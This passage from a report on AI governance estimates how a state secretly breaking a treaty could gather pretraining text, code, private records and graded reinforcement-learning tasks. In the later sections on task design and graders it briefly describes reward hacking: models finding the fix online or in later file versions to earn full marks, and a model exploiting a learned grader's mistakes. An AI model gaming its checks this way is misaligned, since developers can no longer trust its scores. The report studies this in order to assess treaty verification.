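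Recent researchers have mostly looked for ways to raise that number. One way is to increase weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small and so discourages memorising. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that the best value for its largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Its team also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. With both techniques and larger models, they needed 5.17 times less data to match the standard recipe. They then trained one small model to imitate a group of eight, which kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

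*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) reports further gains from smaller batches. A batch is the text a model processes between adjustments to its parameters, and small batches make the adjustments noisier, which seems to delay overfitting. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on only a billion distinct tokens, smaller batches raised the best number of passes through the data from 8 to 20. Other changes, including cutting the documents into new sequences on every pass, raised it to 32. The loss fell from 3.12 to 2.95. For a model a tenth of the size, the best number of passes rose from 40 to 240.

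If such gains carried over to large models, a corpus of 33 trillion tokens could be as useful as one several times larger. But these methods use more compute to save data, which suits a company with plenty of chips better than a program hiding a few. Training with small batches is also slow, because extra chips help less when each batch has less text to divide among them. Min extrapolates to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion distinct tokens. Getting nearly all the benefit from that text would take about 214 passes, or 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s. The experiments used at most 3 billion distinct tokens, so the exact number is unreliable, but a program in a hurry clearly could not repeat its text indefinitely.

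A program could instead loosen its filters and get more text of lower quality. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave better models than one pass over a looser dataset ten times its size, as long as they adjusted the weight decay. But Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text was better without a compute limit. Using 670 million tokens of raw crawl, their models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of five filtered versions. Even adding pages with the words in random order helped.

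These results are compatible because the best filter depends on the amount of compute. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full pool of pre-2023 crawls, about 240 trillion tokens, could outperform filtered text at around 10³⁰ FLOP. The secret program's run would be about 600 times smaller, so the program should filter fairly strictly and train on the remaining text several times, much as lawful developers do now.

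### Websites that block crawlers

Many website owners no longer want AI companies to use their pages. They usually refuse through robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site that crawlers should not visit. Common Crawl's crawler obeys it. Some argue that the supply of public text will run out if enough sites refuse.

Common Crawl's crawls show some signs of shrinking. The October 2025 crawl contained 2.61 billion pages from 47 million hosts (*October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2025), while the August 2026 crawl contained 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. Blocking may be part of the reason, but the totals also vary from month to month, with 1.97 billion pages in March 2026 and 2.19 billion in April. The number of addresses new to the archive barely changed, at about 0.7 billion in both the October and August crawls.

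Blocking crawlers would restrain a secret program less than it restrains lawful companies. A robots.txt file is only a request, and a state breaking a treaty on dangerous AI is unlikely to honour it. Passwords, paywalls and traffic limits are real obstacles, although a state could get past some of them. Large-scale crawling would also leave records at the websites, so a program that ignored their refusals would risk exposure.

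The program might not gain much from ignoring robots.txt files. Common Crawl cites a 2025 COLM paper that found that obeying them had almost no effect on a model's general knowledge. Popular facts appear on many sites, some of which still allow crawling. The result is less reassuring for specialised knowledge that only a few publishers hold.

Refusals also come too late for text that crawlers have already copied. Common Crawl does not alter its raw files after writing them, and thousands of people have downloaded parts of the archive. The archive may include material that publishers want removed. According to PPC Land's *common crawl supplies paywalled content to ai companies despite publisher objections*, an investigation by The Atlantic in November 2025 found millions of paywalled news articles there. Common Crawl called several of the magazine's claims false and misleading.

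### Text that goes out of date

A program that relied entirely on old copies of the web would slowly become out of date, at a rate that depends partly on how much new text people write. *Pre-training under infinite compute* puts the growth of web data at about 3% a year, and Villalobos and colleagues allow for anything between zero and 10%. After five years, a frozen collection would be 86% of the size of the stock at that time if growth were 3%, or 62% if it were 10%. Some of the newer text would be AI-generated, which developers often try to filter out, so the loss of useful human writing would be smaller than those figures suggest.

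Developers already accept fairly old text. *Olmo 3*, published in December 2025, used web pages and academic PDFs from no later than December 2024, a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, and papers from arXiv, an online research archive, from no later than April 2023. The date hardly matters for most of what a model learns in pretraining, such as grammar, arithmetic, established science and how to follow an argument.

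The gaps would be in recent events, new software and new research. For a program building a model to do AI research, the most serious gap would be methods other researchers had published since the agreement.

Filling these gaps would take very little text. The almost 4 million arXiv documents in the *Olmo 3* pool contain 21.4 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the total. A program could add a few years of papers and software manuals late in training, or give the model the relevant documents when a task requires them. It could also keep downloading the monthly crawls, as lawful users around the world would.

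An agreement could make newer text scarcer by changing what people publish. The strict draft would ban some research on better algorithms, which would also end the papers describing that research. The secret program would then have to discover those algorithms itself, however much of the web it had copied.

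## Code, specialised records and user data

Even if web text is plentiful, a secret program could arguably run short of "high-quality data". The phrase covers several kinds of data with different owners. Anyone can download public code. Publishers, hospitals, factories and armies keep records that mostly never reach the web, and AI companies hold logs of what people ask their products to do.

### Public code

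The largest open collection of source code, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, contains more than 110 TB of files from 224 million repositories, or software projects, on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The files take up 53 TB on Hugging Face's servers, so a ten-gigabit connection could download them all in about twelve hours.

Most developers would prefer the training subset, from which Hugging Face removed near-copies, machine-generated files and files that were mostly raw data. It is far larger than the subsets of earlier versions.

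| Version | Code up to | All files | Training subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | 2022 | 6.4 TB | About 200 billion tokens |
| The Stack v2 | 2023 | 67.5 TB | About 550 billion tokens |
| The Stack v3 | August 2025 | 113.7 TB | About 4.9 trillion tokens |

The training subset grew ninefold in the two years between the second and third versions, while the full collection less than doubled. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* attributes part of the jump to a bug that had made the second version discard more files than its creators intended. It also warns that a 2025 crawl includes a substantial amount of code that AI models wrote or helped to write.

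Much of the collection is also fairly trivial. A preview of the training subset shows a calculator, two portfolio websites and a practice navigation bar. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) crawled GitHub and kept only repositories with at least 10 stars, a rough sign of quality. That left about 187 billion tokens.

The secret program in the worked example needs 76 trillion tokens of all kinds, and The Stack v3 would supply about 6% of them in one pass. If code can be repeated as many times as web text, four passes would supply about a quarter, which is probably more code than the program would use.

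Training on code seems to improve more than a model's programming. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reviews earlier studies and reports that adding code consistently improved reasoning across subjects and model sizes. Langlais and colleagues cite work linking code to better mathematics, world knowledge and structured output. These effects are hard to measure because removing code from a corpus also makes the corpus smaller. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) notes that one earlier experiment did not correct for this. The paper's own experiments control for the volume of data, and also test the effect of adding code to a fixed amount of ordinary text.

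A frontier model probably does require a lot of code, but the need for code does not limit a secret program, because the program can download it.

### Private code and workplace records

The Stack v3 has one snapshot of each project, without the history of changes, the bug reports or the pull requests, which are proposed changes that other programmers review before accepting. An AI agent meant to do a programmer's job could learn from failed fixes and reviewers' reasons for objecting, which a finished file doesn't show.

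*Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) started with 590.7 million bug reports and pull requests from a public archive of GitHub activity and kept the 108.1 million that had received a response. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) turned about 10 million pull requests into 68.6 billion tokens of training text.

Private repositories might still be better. Savenkov (2026), in *CIDR*, describes 4,687 that the data vendor Fermatix AI obtained from companies, with 3.2 million recorded changes and 441,000 pull requests. Savenkov argues that commercial systems are larger and older than most public ones and contain business logic that hobby projects lack. But nearly three quarters of the repositories in this collection have no automated tests, and only half have a file explaining what the project is. The collection's 45 billion characters come to roughly 11 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of The Stack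 v3's training subset.

Savenkov also trained a small coding model on about 300 million tokens from the collection and tested it on companies' code it had not seen. The model got better at predicting TypeScript (by 8.4%) and PHP (by 5.3%), but slightly worse at predicting JavaScript and Python. Its scores on standard tests of writing short functions fell, although only the TypeScript drop was statistically significant. The experiment did not include a model trained on the same amount of public code, so it can't show that private code is better.

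AI companies are paying for private records, including those of companies that have shut down. Spirit Airlines stopped flying in May 2026, and in August Google won an auction for its internal data. Bomey (2026) reported in *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* that Google planned to use the data to improve its AI models. According to Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026), the $10 million would buy about 100 million emails, 500 million chat messages and 20.6 million documents, but in November the sale still needed a judge's approval.

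Internal company records appeal to AI developers because the records of one piece of work connect to each other. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news agency, gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. The complaint is in a support ticket, the engineers' discussion of the cause is in a chat, the solution is in an email, and the code change is on GitHub. Together they show how people fix such a problem. The article reports that Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, offered a startup up to $300,000 for its internal records, but the startup refused.

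Nobody has shown publicly how much these records help. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that no company has released tests comparing them with the alternatives. The sums paid for them are small compared with the cost of the chips. 财联社 reports that one broker has handled at least $100 million of these deals so far in 2026, while the 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents would cost about $20 billion at $40,000 each.

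A state could order its own software companies, banks and ministries to hand over decades of code and correspondence, but with each order, more people would know that someone was collecting it.

### Books and the Anthropic settlement

Copyright law can make books very expensive for an AI company. In July 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco gave final approval to a settlement in which Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes the settlement as the largest known in an American copyright case, and the lawsuit as one of dozens that copyright owners have brought.

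Anthropic's settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). An earlier judge in the case found that training on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites.

If the average book has 100,000 words, the books in the settlement contain about 64 billion tokens, or 0.2% of DeepSeek's corpus for V4. Anthropic's payment for them would buy 37,500 H100s. That is a high price for a small addition to the total, though books may well be worth more per token than web pages because they are long and edited.

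Copyright liability would not bind a state as it bound Anthropic. Anthropic had to pay because authors found out what it had copied and an American court had power over its assets. Authors can't sue a program they don't know about, and the cheating state controls its own courts. Even if the program had to pay the same amount, this would add only 7.5% to the cost of its chips. The websites that supplied Anthropic already held scans of millions of books.

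Journals are probably no harder for a state to get. Its universities already subscribe to many of them, and its national library may hold others. Strict copyright enforcement therefore hinders lawful developers more than it hinders the cheater.

### What a government can assemble by order

Pirate websites are less useful for finding clinical, industrial and military records. To get them, a company would have to negotiate with each hospital or factory, and an army would probably refuse. A government can order many of these institutions to share their records, and a national programme in China shows what a government can collect.

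Chinese officials declared data a factor of production in 2020, putting it in the same category as land and labour. *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, says the government followed this in 2022 with a broad plan for commercial use of data, after a crackdown on technology companies that collected data without state oversight. The National Data Administration, a government agency, now promotes building "high-quality datasets" for AI.

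Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) reported an official total of over 1,565 petabytes at the end of June, in fields including scientific research, manufacturing and healthcare. GDN Online (2026) reported that the totals had risen to more than 126,000 datasets and 1,815 petabytes by August.

Very little of this data can be distinct text. At four bytes per token, 1,815 petabytes would be about 450,000 trillion tokens, nearly 900 times the central estimate for the whole indexed web. Most of the volume is presumably images, video and sensor readings, perhaps with a lot of duplication. A robot maker might want recordings from a factory floor, but they would be of little use for training a model to write software or do AI research.

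A single total also makes the data look more unified than it is. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, reports that Beijing's goal is "physically distributed but logically centralized" data, meaning that agencies keep their own records while a national platform makes them available for training AI. The platform began trial operation at the end of April 2026. A month later, by official count, it had released 1,350 datasets, about 1% of the national total.

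Beijing has been trying to fix this fragmentation. The National Data Administration's *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"*, which covers 2024 to 2026, aimed to break down bureaucratic barriers between holders of data. The World Internet Conference (2026) reported in March that 26 government departments had jointly chosen 104 pilot cases. The coordination needed just to choose pilots suggests that a central order alone does not produce a usable dataset.

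Data quality is another problem. The draft of the National Data Administration's *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) described data as a growing bottleneck for Chinese AI, particularly for robots and other systems that deal with the physical world. According to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026), the six-part final plan is meant to address problems including annotation bottlenecks and poor quality. Some records are also missing for political reasons. USCC describes how the Chinese government cancelled official economic series and banned private estimates that made the economy look bad. A model trained on the remaining data would learn a flattering picture of the economy.

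A Chinese ministry's records are somewhat limited in usefulness because they are mostly in Chinese. Hugging Face notes that most of the natural-language text in The Stack v3 is English, so a program that combined the two would have text in both languages. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* concluded in 2024 that each country had certain advantages in data, and the newer figures don't clearly contradict that.

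Whether access to state records limits a program depends on what the program is for. A model meant to speed up AI research has little use for hospital files, but one meant to plan military operations might need military records, as Gupta and colleagues' argument about narrow data implies. The state already has its own military records but not its rivals', and its authority at home cannot produce data about a kind of war it has never fought.

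### The missing customers

A lawful AI company sees what millions of people ask for and where its model fails them. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post about companies that might hide very rapid AI progress, mentions the objection that training powerful models might require these user interactions. If so, a developer would have to offer an up-to-date model to many customers, which a secret program can't do. The post calls this and several other objections reasonable but not damning, and offers no evidence for or against this one.

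Usage data could show developers which tasks people care about and reveal failures that no tester thought of. It could also provide feedback on answers, since a user who rewrites an answer or gives up has in effect graded it. But usage data does not look essential, because DeepSeek and the GLM-5 team have published post-training recipes that rely mainly on other material. This evidence is weak, because both developers also have lawful products with many users and may have learned from them in ways that are hard to see in a technical report.

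A secret program also has less to learn from the public than a company does, because it does not need its model to be good at writing wedding speeches or handling customer complaints. Its users would be its own researchers, and their requests would be close to the work the program wants done. A thousand researchers sending 100 requests a day would produce over 36 million requests a year. These would be much less varied than a popular chatbot's logs, which matters if logs are useful because of their variety.

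Under Plan A, the state could probably also get the chatbot's logs from its lawful companies. The logs would be plentiful, since the World Internet Conference reported that China's daily use of AI, measured in tokens, had grown more than a thousandfold in two years. The Jamestown Foundation says that officially approved data exchanges let the Chinese government audit and track data flows. This power applies to data in general and isn't evidence that Beijing already collects chatbot logs to train models. But a government willing to hide half a million chips would presumably be willing to request the logs. Keeping such requests secret would be harder in a country where courts and companies can resist them.

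The strict draft would leave fewer lawful products to draw on. The state might have only logs from before the agreement, which would become less useful as its model changed.

It is still unclear whether logs from a weaker model are good enough. The forum post suggests that a secretive company could keep selling less capable models, but presents this as a way to raise money. The requests themselves should still be useful as training data. Someone who wants to know why a program crashes has the same problem whichever model they ask, and the secret model can make its own attempt at an answer. Complaints and corrections are less useful because they are about the weaker model's mistakes.

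People also tend to choose tasks that their model can handle. Few would give a month-long research project to a chatbot that loses track after an hour, so its logs would contain few examples of the hardest work. This gap might not matter at first, because under Plan A the program could spend years catching up with the lawful companies, and until it did, the logs would come from models at least as good as its own. Once it passed them, customers would not be giving lawful models the tasks that only the secret model could do, so the program would have to invent those tasks and check the results itself.

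## Reasoning traces and graded tasks

Developers already invent tasks and check the results to teach models to reason, because ordinary text contains little reasoning. People tend to publish their conclusions without explaining how they reached them. Suppose a textbook asks for the positive whole number n that makes n⁴ + 289 a perfect square. Its solution would write the square as m², factor 289 into (m − n²)(m + n²), and arrive at n = 12 within a few lines. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) print a model's attempt at a longer problem that ends in the same equation. The model describes the problem as a staircase, switches to calculus, flags its result as possibly too simple, rechecks its steps and finally substitutes 12 to confirm the answer. They argue that human solutions often omit such reflection and checking, so a model that only imitates those solutions may learn to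 do neither.

A developer could pay people to write down everything they think, but it would take a lot of people. The mathematical traces that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 totaled about 2.4 billion tokens, which would take roughly 900 working years to write at 1,000 words an hour. DeepSeek instead generated them with a model that had learned to reason by trial and error.

### Learning from graded attempts

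The usual method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, most open-weight models are trained with some variant of it.

The model attempts a problem several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A checker grades each attempt, typically giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training software then calculates each attempt's advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the rest of the group:

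Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the attempt's grade, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all grades in the group. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure about −0.58.

The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the six failures less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment so that a few lucky attempts can't change the model too much. The grade covers the whole attempt, so a pointless remark in a successful attempt also becomes more likely. But over many problems, useful habits such as checking a result turn up more often in successes than in failures, so the model gradually adopts them.

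| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, each grade equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. A problem is therefore useful only to a model that solves it sometimes but not always. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 16 attempts have a 28% chance of including a success, while 64 attempts have a 73% chance. Harder problems therefore use more computing power, even when the individual attempts aren't any longer.

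### DeepSeek-R1 and its successors

In January 2025, DeepSeek published results from applying this method to V3-Base, a model that had finished pretraining but not post-training. The model made 16 attempts at each question in mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek supplied no worked solutions and used simple rules to reward correct answers and a required format. After about 5.3 million attempts, the resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, up from 15.6% at the start of training. Its answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

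R1-Zero built on what its base model, V3-Base, had already learned, though. DeepSeek says V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. It says it did not include those answers deliberately. A secret program that trained on recent web pages would probably get the same advantage.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, with more human help. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style, a model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. This produced a few thousand examples. After another round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had the model write more reasoning examples, discarded those with wrong answers, and kept about 600,000. DeepSeek added another 200,000 examples of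 writing, translation and other work, some of them from V3's fine-tuning data.

People therefore contributed mostly questions. DeepSeek had roughly 80,000 questions with checkable answers, including exam and competition problems, GitHub bug reports and puzzles from the web. Some of the logic puzzles were synthetic. For programming problems without public test cases, a model wrote candidate tests, and DeepSeek kept the ones that accepted correct programs and rejected faulty ones.

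Training R1-Zero and R1 took 147,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. DeepSeek puts the cost at $294,000, not counting the pretraining of V3-Base. The 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents in the worked example could supply that many chip-hours in about 18 minutes.

R1 improved much less at repairing real software, because software tests took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on these tasks. It solved 49.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. Developers soon extended reinforcement learning to this kind of work. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, which rewarded a medium-sized model for producing code changes similar to those that programmers had made. The model solved 41.0% of the same tasks. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that DeepSeek used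 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its later V3.2 model.

Other developers have since published enough for a competent team to repeat the process. Prime Intellect, an American company, trained INTELLECT-3 from a base model that Zhipu had released, using up to 512 H200 chips. It published the complete recipe, the software and many of the environments alongside the *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report*. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 chip-hours studying how results improve with compute, and fitted S-shaped curves that can help a developer predict those results. A secret program would not have to invent the basic method, though the leading American companies presumably know unpublished tricks.

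### What the tasks cost

When a model produces its own reasoning traces, the program still needs a supply of good graded tasks. Barber and Denain studied the market for these tasks for Epoch AI, which also produced the standard estimate of how much public text exists. In early 2026, they gathered evidence from 18 people at AI developers and at the startups that sell tasks to those developers.

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, with a few very complex software tasks reaching $20,000. For some tasks, the simulated setting costs extra. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful imitation of a workplace program such as Slack can cost $300,000. However, a developer can use one setting for hundreds of tasks.

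Writing 100,000 tasks at these prices would cost between $20 million and $200 million, at most 1% of the $20 billion that the hidden chips would cost. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how many tasks a frontier model needs, so 100,000 is only a plausible round number, somewhat more than DeepSeek used for R1. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, which would buy at least 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. Even a million tasks would cost at most a tenth as much as the chips.

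Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. If the ordinary prices are for shared licences, exclusive rights to 100,000 tasks could cost between $80 million and $1 billion. Lawful companies pay for exclusivity to keep good tasks from competitors, but a secret program would have little reason to pay for it.

Training on the tasks could cost more than writing them. Barber and Denain quote an estimate of about $2,400 in compute per task, or $240 million for 100,000 tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, who work at Mechanize, a company that sells tasks, made the estimate in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025). They projected that an average attempt would soon take 500,000 tokens, and valued the tokens at $15 per million, the price customers then paid for Grok 4, a leading model. With 64 attempts, each use of a task costs $480, and they assumed that developers use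 each task five times.

This figure may be too high. Customer prices usually include a profit, which a program using its own chips doesn't pay. Erdil and colleagues also say that DeepSeek made 64 attempts per question for R1, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports 16. At 16 attempts, the compute cost would be $600 per task. Longer attempts or several agents working together could raise it again.

For a secret program, the relevant measure is time on the hidden chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed, $240 million would buy 120 million chip-hours, or ten days on the whole cluster. Counting operations gives a longer time for a very large model. Under these assumptions, the attempts would total 16 trillion tokens. A sparse model with 2.5 trillion active parameters would need about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to generate them and train on them, or nearly 20 days on the whole cluster. In practice it would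 take longer, because chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training on it.

Erdil and colleagues argue that developers should spend more on each task as they spend more on computing, because poor tasks waste expensive chip time. Erdil and colleagues have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but their argument is especially strong for a secret program, which can replace money more easily than hidden chips. Such a program should therefore be willing to pay for the best tasks available.

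Reinforcement learning may also be an inefficient use of those chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a model learns from every token in pretraining, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands or millions of tokens for a single grade. In a reply to this line of argument, Epoch AI notes that public data is limited and that developers have probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models. If the inefficiency remains large, the program will run short of chip time before tasks.

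### Why good tasks are hard to make

A badly designed checker can teach a model to cheat. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named this problem, known as reward hacking, as a top concern. A model asked to fix a bug might search the web for the solution, or look through the project's files for a later version that contains the fix. Either shortcut earns full marks without teaching the model to fix bugs. Finding these loopholes usually takes many rounds of testing.

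Matching a task's difficulty to the model's ability is another problem. Several interviewees wanted the model to solve a new task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer might replace the task with a harder one. A useful collection therefore has tasks at many levels, including some the model can't solve yet but will as it improves.

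The main bottleneck is maintaining quality while producing more tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy but managing them and checking their work was hard. Some contractors secretly have a language model do the work. If an expert costs $100 an hour and labour is the whole price, a $2,000 task takes 20 hours, and 100,000 such tasks would occupy 1,000 people for a year. At $200 per task, 100 people would be enough. A state could find enough experts, but experienced managers would be scarcer.

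Evidence from late 2026 suggests that quality is still a problem. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry, describes developers testing whether purchased data improves their models and blacklisting suppliers whose data is a mess. It also says that OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, and that a check of 138 tasks from the benchmark found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Human reviewers had selected the benchmark's 500 tasks as fair and solvable.

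### Where a state could get them

Under Plan A, a secret program could copy the tasks its state's lawful companies had bought or built. A task that a leading model solves every time is no longer useful for training that model, but may be the right difficulty for a weaker one, so the program, being behind, could use these older tasks until it caught up. Under the strict draft, it would have only tasks from before the agreement, and would need new ones once its model could reliably solve those.

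Chinese developers have bought many of their tasks from abroad. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays an estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. This includes some reinforcement learning environments, but nobody has published a separate figure for them. An American ban on those sales would hurt the developers, though probably less each year, because China's own data industry is growing. 虎嗅网 reports that in September 2026 UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was discussing a $300 million investment at a $2.5 billion valuation.

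Chinese prices seem broadly similar to those in Barber and Denain's study. Recordings of what a user did in a program cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, or roughly $140 to $420, and a complete record of a piece of work can cost about 10,000 yuan, or $1,400. The comparison is loose because these recordings are raw material for graded tasks. An order for 10,000 of the cheaper recordings would cost up to 30 million yuan, a normal size for the industry.

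The program could also download tasks for free. In July 2026, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* converted 23 public collections to one format, with about 198,000 software tasks, 28,600 command-line tasks and 137,600 tasks that involve searching for information. Many of the tasks do not work as published. Prime Intellect tested several software collections by applying the known correct fix, which the checker should accept, and by changing nothing, which the checker should reject.

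| Collection | Original tasks | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

About half of these tasks were still usable. If the same were true of all 365,000, the public stock would contain more than 180,000 usable tasks. Some of the rest could probably be repaired, since broken software packages were a common cause of failure.

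This validation can't catch every fault. A checker built from a programmer's original tests might require a particular error message or internal function name. It will accept the original fix but reject an equally good one that words the message differently, so training teaches the model that correct work is wrong. Prime Intellect also admits that hiding the answers reduces cheating but doesn't rule it out, because the agent works in the same environment as the checker.

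A program could get more tasks by converting public code itself. Kourabi and Patel describe a largely automatic process that starts with 450,000 pull requests from 30,000 GitHub projects. Filters keep changes that solve a described problem and include tests. A language model then works out how to install each project, and software runs the tests before and after the programmer's change. At least one test must fail before the change, all the failing tests must pass afterwards, and the change must not break anything else. The process yielded 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the number of pull requests it started with.

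At the same yield, the 10 million pull requests collected for *daVinci-Dev* would produce about 470,000 tasks, or 90,000 if only a fifth passed strict validation. The real yield could be quite different because the projects and programming languages vary. But the raw material for software tasks is abundant, and a state could apply the same process to its own companies' private code.

### Tasks that models write

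Models can now write entire tasks, including the setting and the checker. For Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026), more than 1,000 agents using Zhipu's GLM-5.1 model wrote 4,504 tasks in 1,040 subject areas. They worked in parallel for several days with little supervision.

Each agent began by writing an easy task. In one, a customer wants a Swedish massage, and the model has to search a spa's database and make a booking. The agent also had to supply a correct solution and a program that accepted the solution and rejected the untouched database. A weaker model, GPT-5-mini, then attempted the task 20 times. If its success rate was in the target range, the agent wrote a harder version, up to four times. In the hardest spa task, a pregnant customer with sensitive skin asks for a gentle massage within a budget. GLM-5.1 usually booked the "Prenatal Massage", which sounds suitable, although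 the database listed its pressure as medium.

Most of the tasks were too easy for GLM-5.1. Its success rate on the hardest ones had a mean of 79% and a median of 98%. The tasks still seem useful for training weaker models. Fine-tuning a smaller model on 4,417 of GLM-5.1's attempts raised its score from 18.9% to 52.3% on a test of calling software tools, and from 0.6% to 12.1% on a harder test. The developer's own finished version of that model, trained on far more data, scored 73.5% and 45.5%.

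A program trying to build a model stronger than any it has can use an existing model to write software tasks that the model cannot reliably solve, because damaging code is easier than repairing it. SWE-smith, one of the collections in *Scaling Agentic RL*, contains about 88,000 tasks made by planting bugs in working projects and keeping those that break an existing test. Kourabi and Patel note that such bugs can add volume and cover more of the code, but real pull requests are better examples of how software goes wrong. A program could use both kinds of task.

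People are still needed. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 investors put $40 million into Bespoke Labs, which builds training environments. Investors would have little reason to do so if developers could already get equally good tasks by asking a model for them. But automation reduces the number of experts a program needs, and the supervising staff could be few enough to keep in one building.

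### Work that is hard to check

Software tasks are easy to scale because a computer can check the result by running it. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* identifies the checker as the most important part of an environment, especially whether a computer can execute it. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, improved most in subjects with checkable answers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it could not easily tell whether they were correct. Software that checks formally written proofs has since made this less of a problem.

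A secret program would probably care most about AI research, much of which can be checked with enough compute. For example, an agent might have to train a small language model to a certain level as quickly as possible and be graded on its finishing time. The program's own staff would be well qualified to write such tasks. However, small experiments may not show which ideas work in a large training run, so grading those ideas properly requires large experiments.

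If each attempt at a task used 1,000 H100-equivalents for a day, 64 attempts would take 1.5 million chip-hours, or about three hours of the whole hidden cluster. The cluster could get through about 780 such tasks in a hundred days if it did nothing else, so the program could write thousands of research tasks but would lack the compute to run most of them. A lawful developer with 200 times the chips could get through about 156,000 in the same time. The smaller developer would therefore run short of compute-heavy experiments first, although the larger one would run short of public text first.

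When a model grades work that no test can check, such as a financial analysis, the model being trained may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. In one of DeepSeek's experiments with a grader trained to reward helpful answers, the grades kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. So DeepSeek used graders of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

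Written criteria, like those DeepSeek used for V4, can make a grader more reliable. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to define good work in their fields. Kourabi and Patel found in January 2026 that people still wrote most of these criteria, although some companies were trying to have models write them.

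## Human preference labels and expert judgement

Before developers used written criteria, they mostly graded uncheckable work with preference labels. A person read two answers to the same question and picked the better one. This is easier than scoring each answer out of ten, and much easier than writing a program to score them. But people can't judge every attempt a model makes during reinforcement learning, so developers use the labels to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answers people would choose.

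### How preference labels steer a model

A reward model reads a question and an answer and produces a single number, r. The standard formula turns two of these numbers into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

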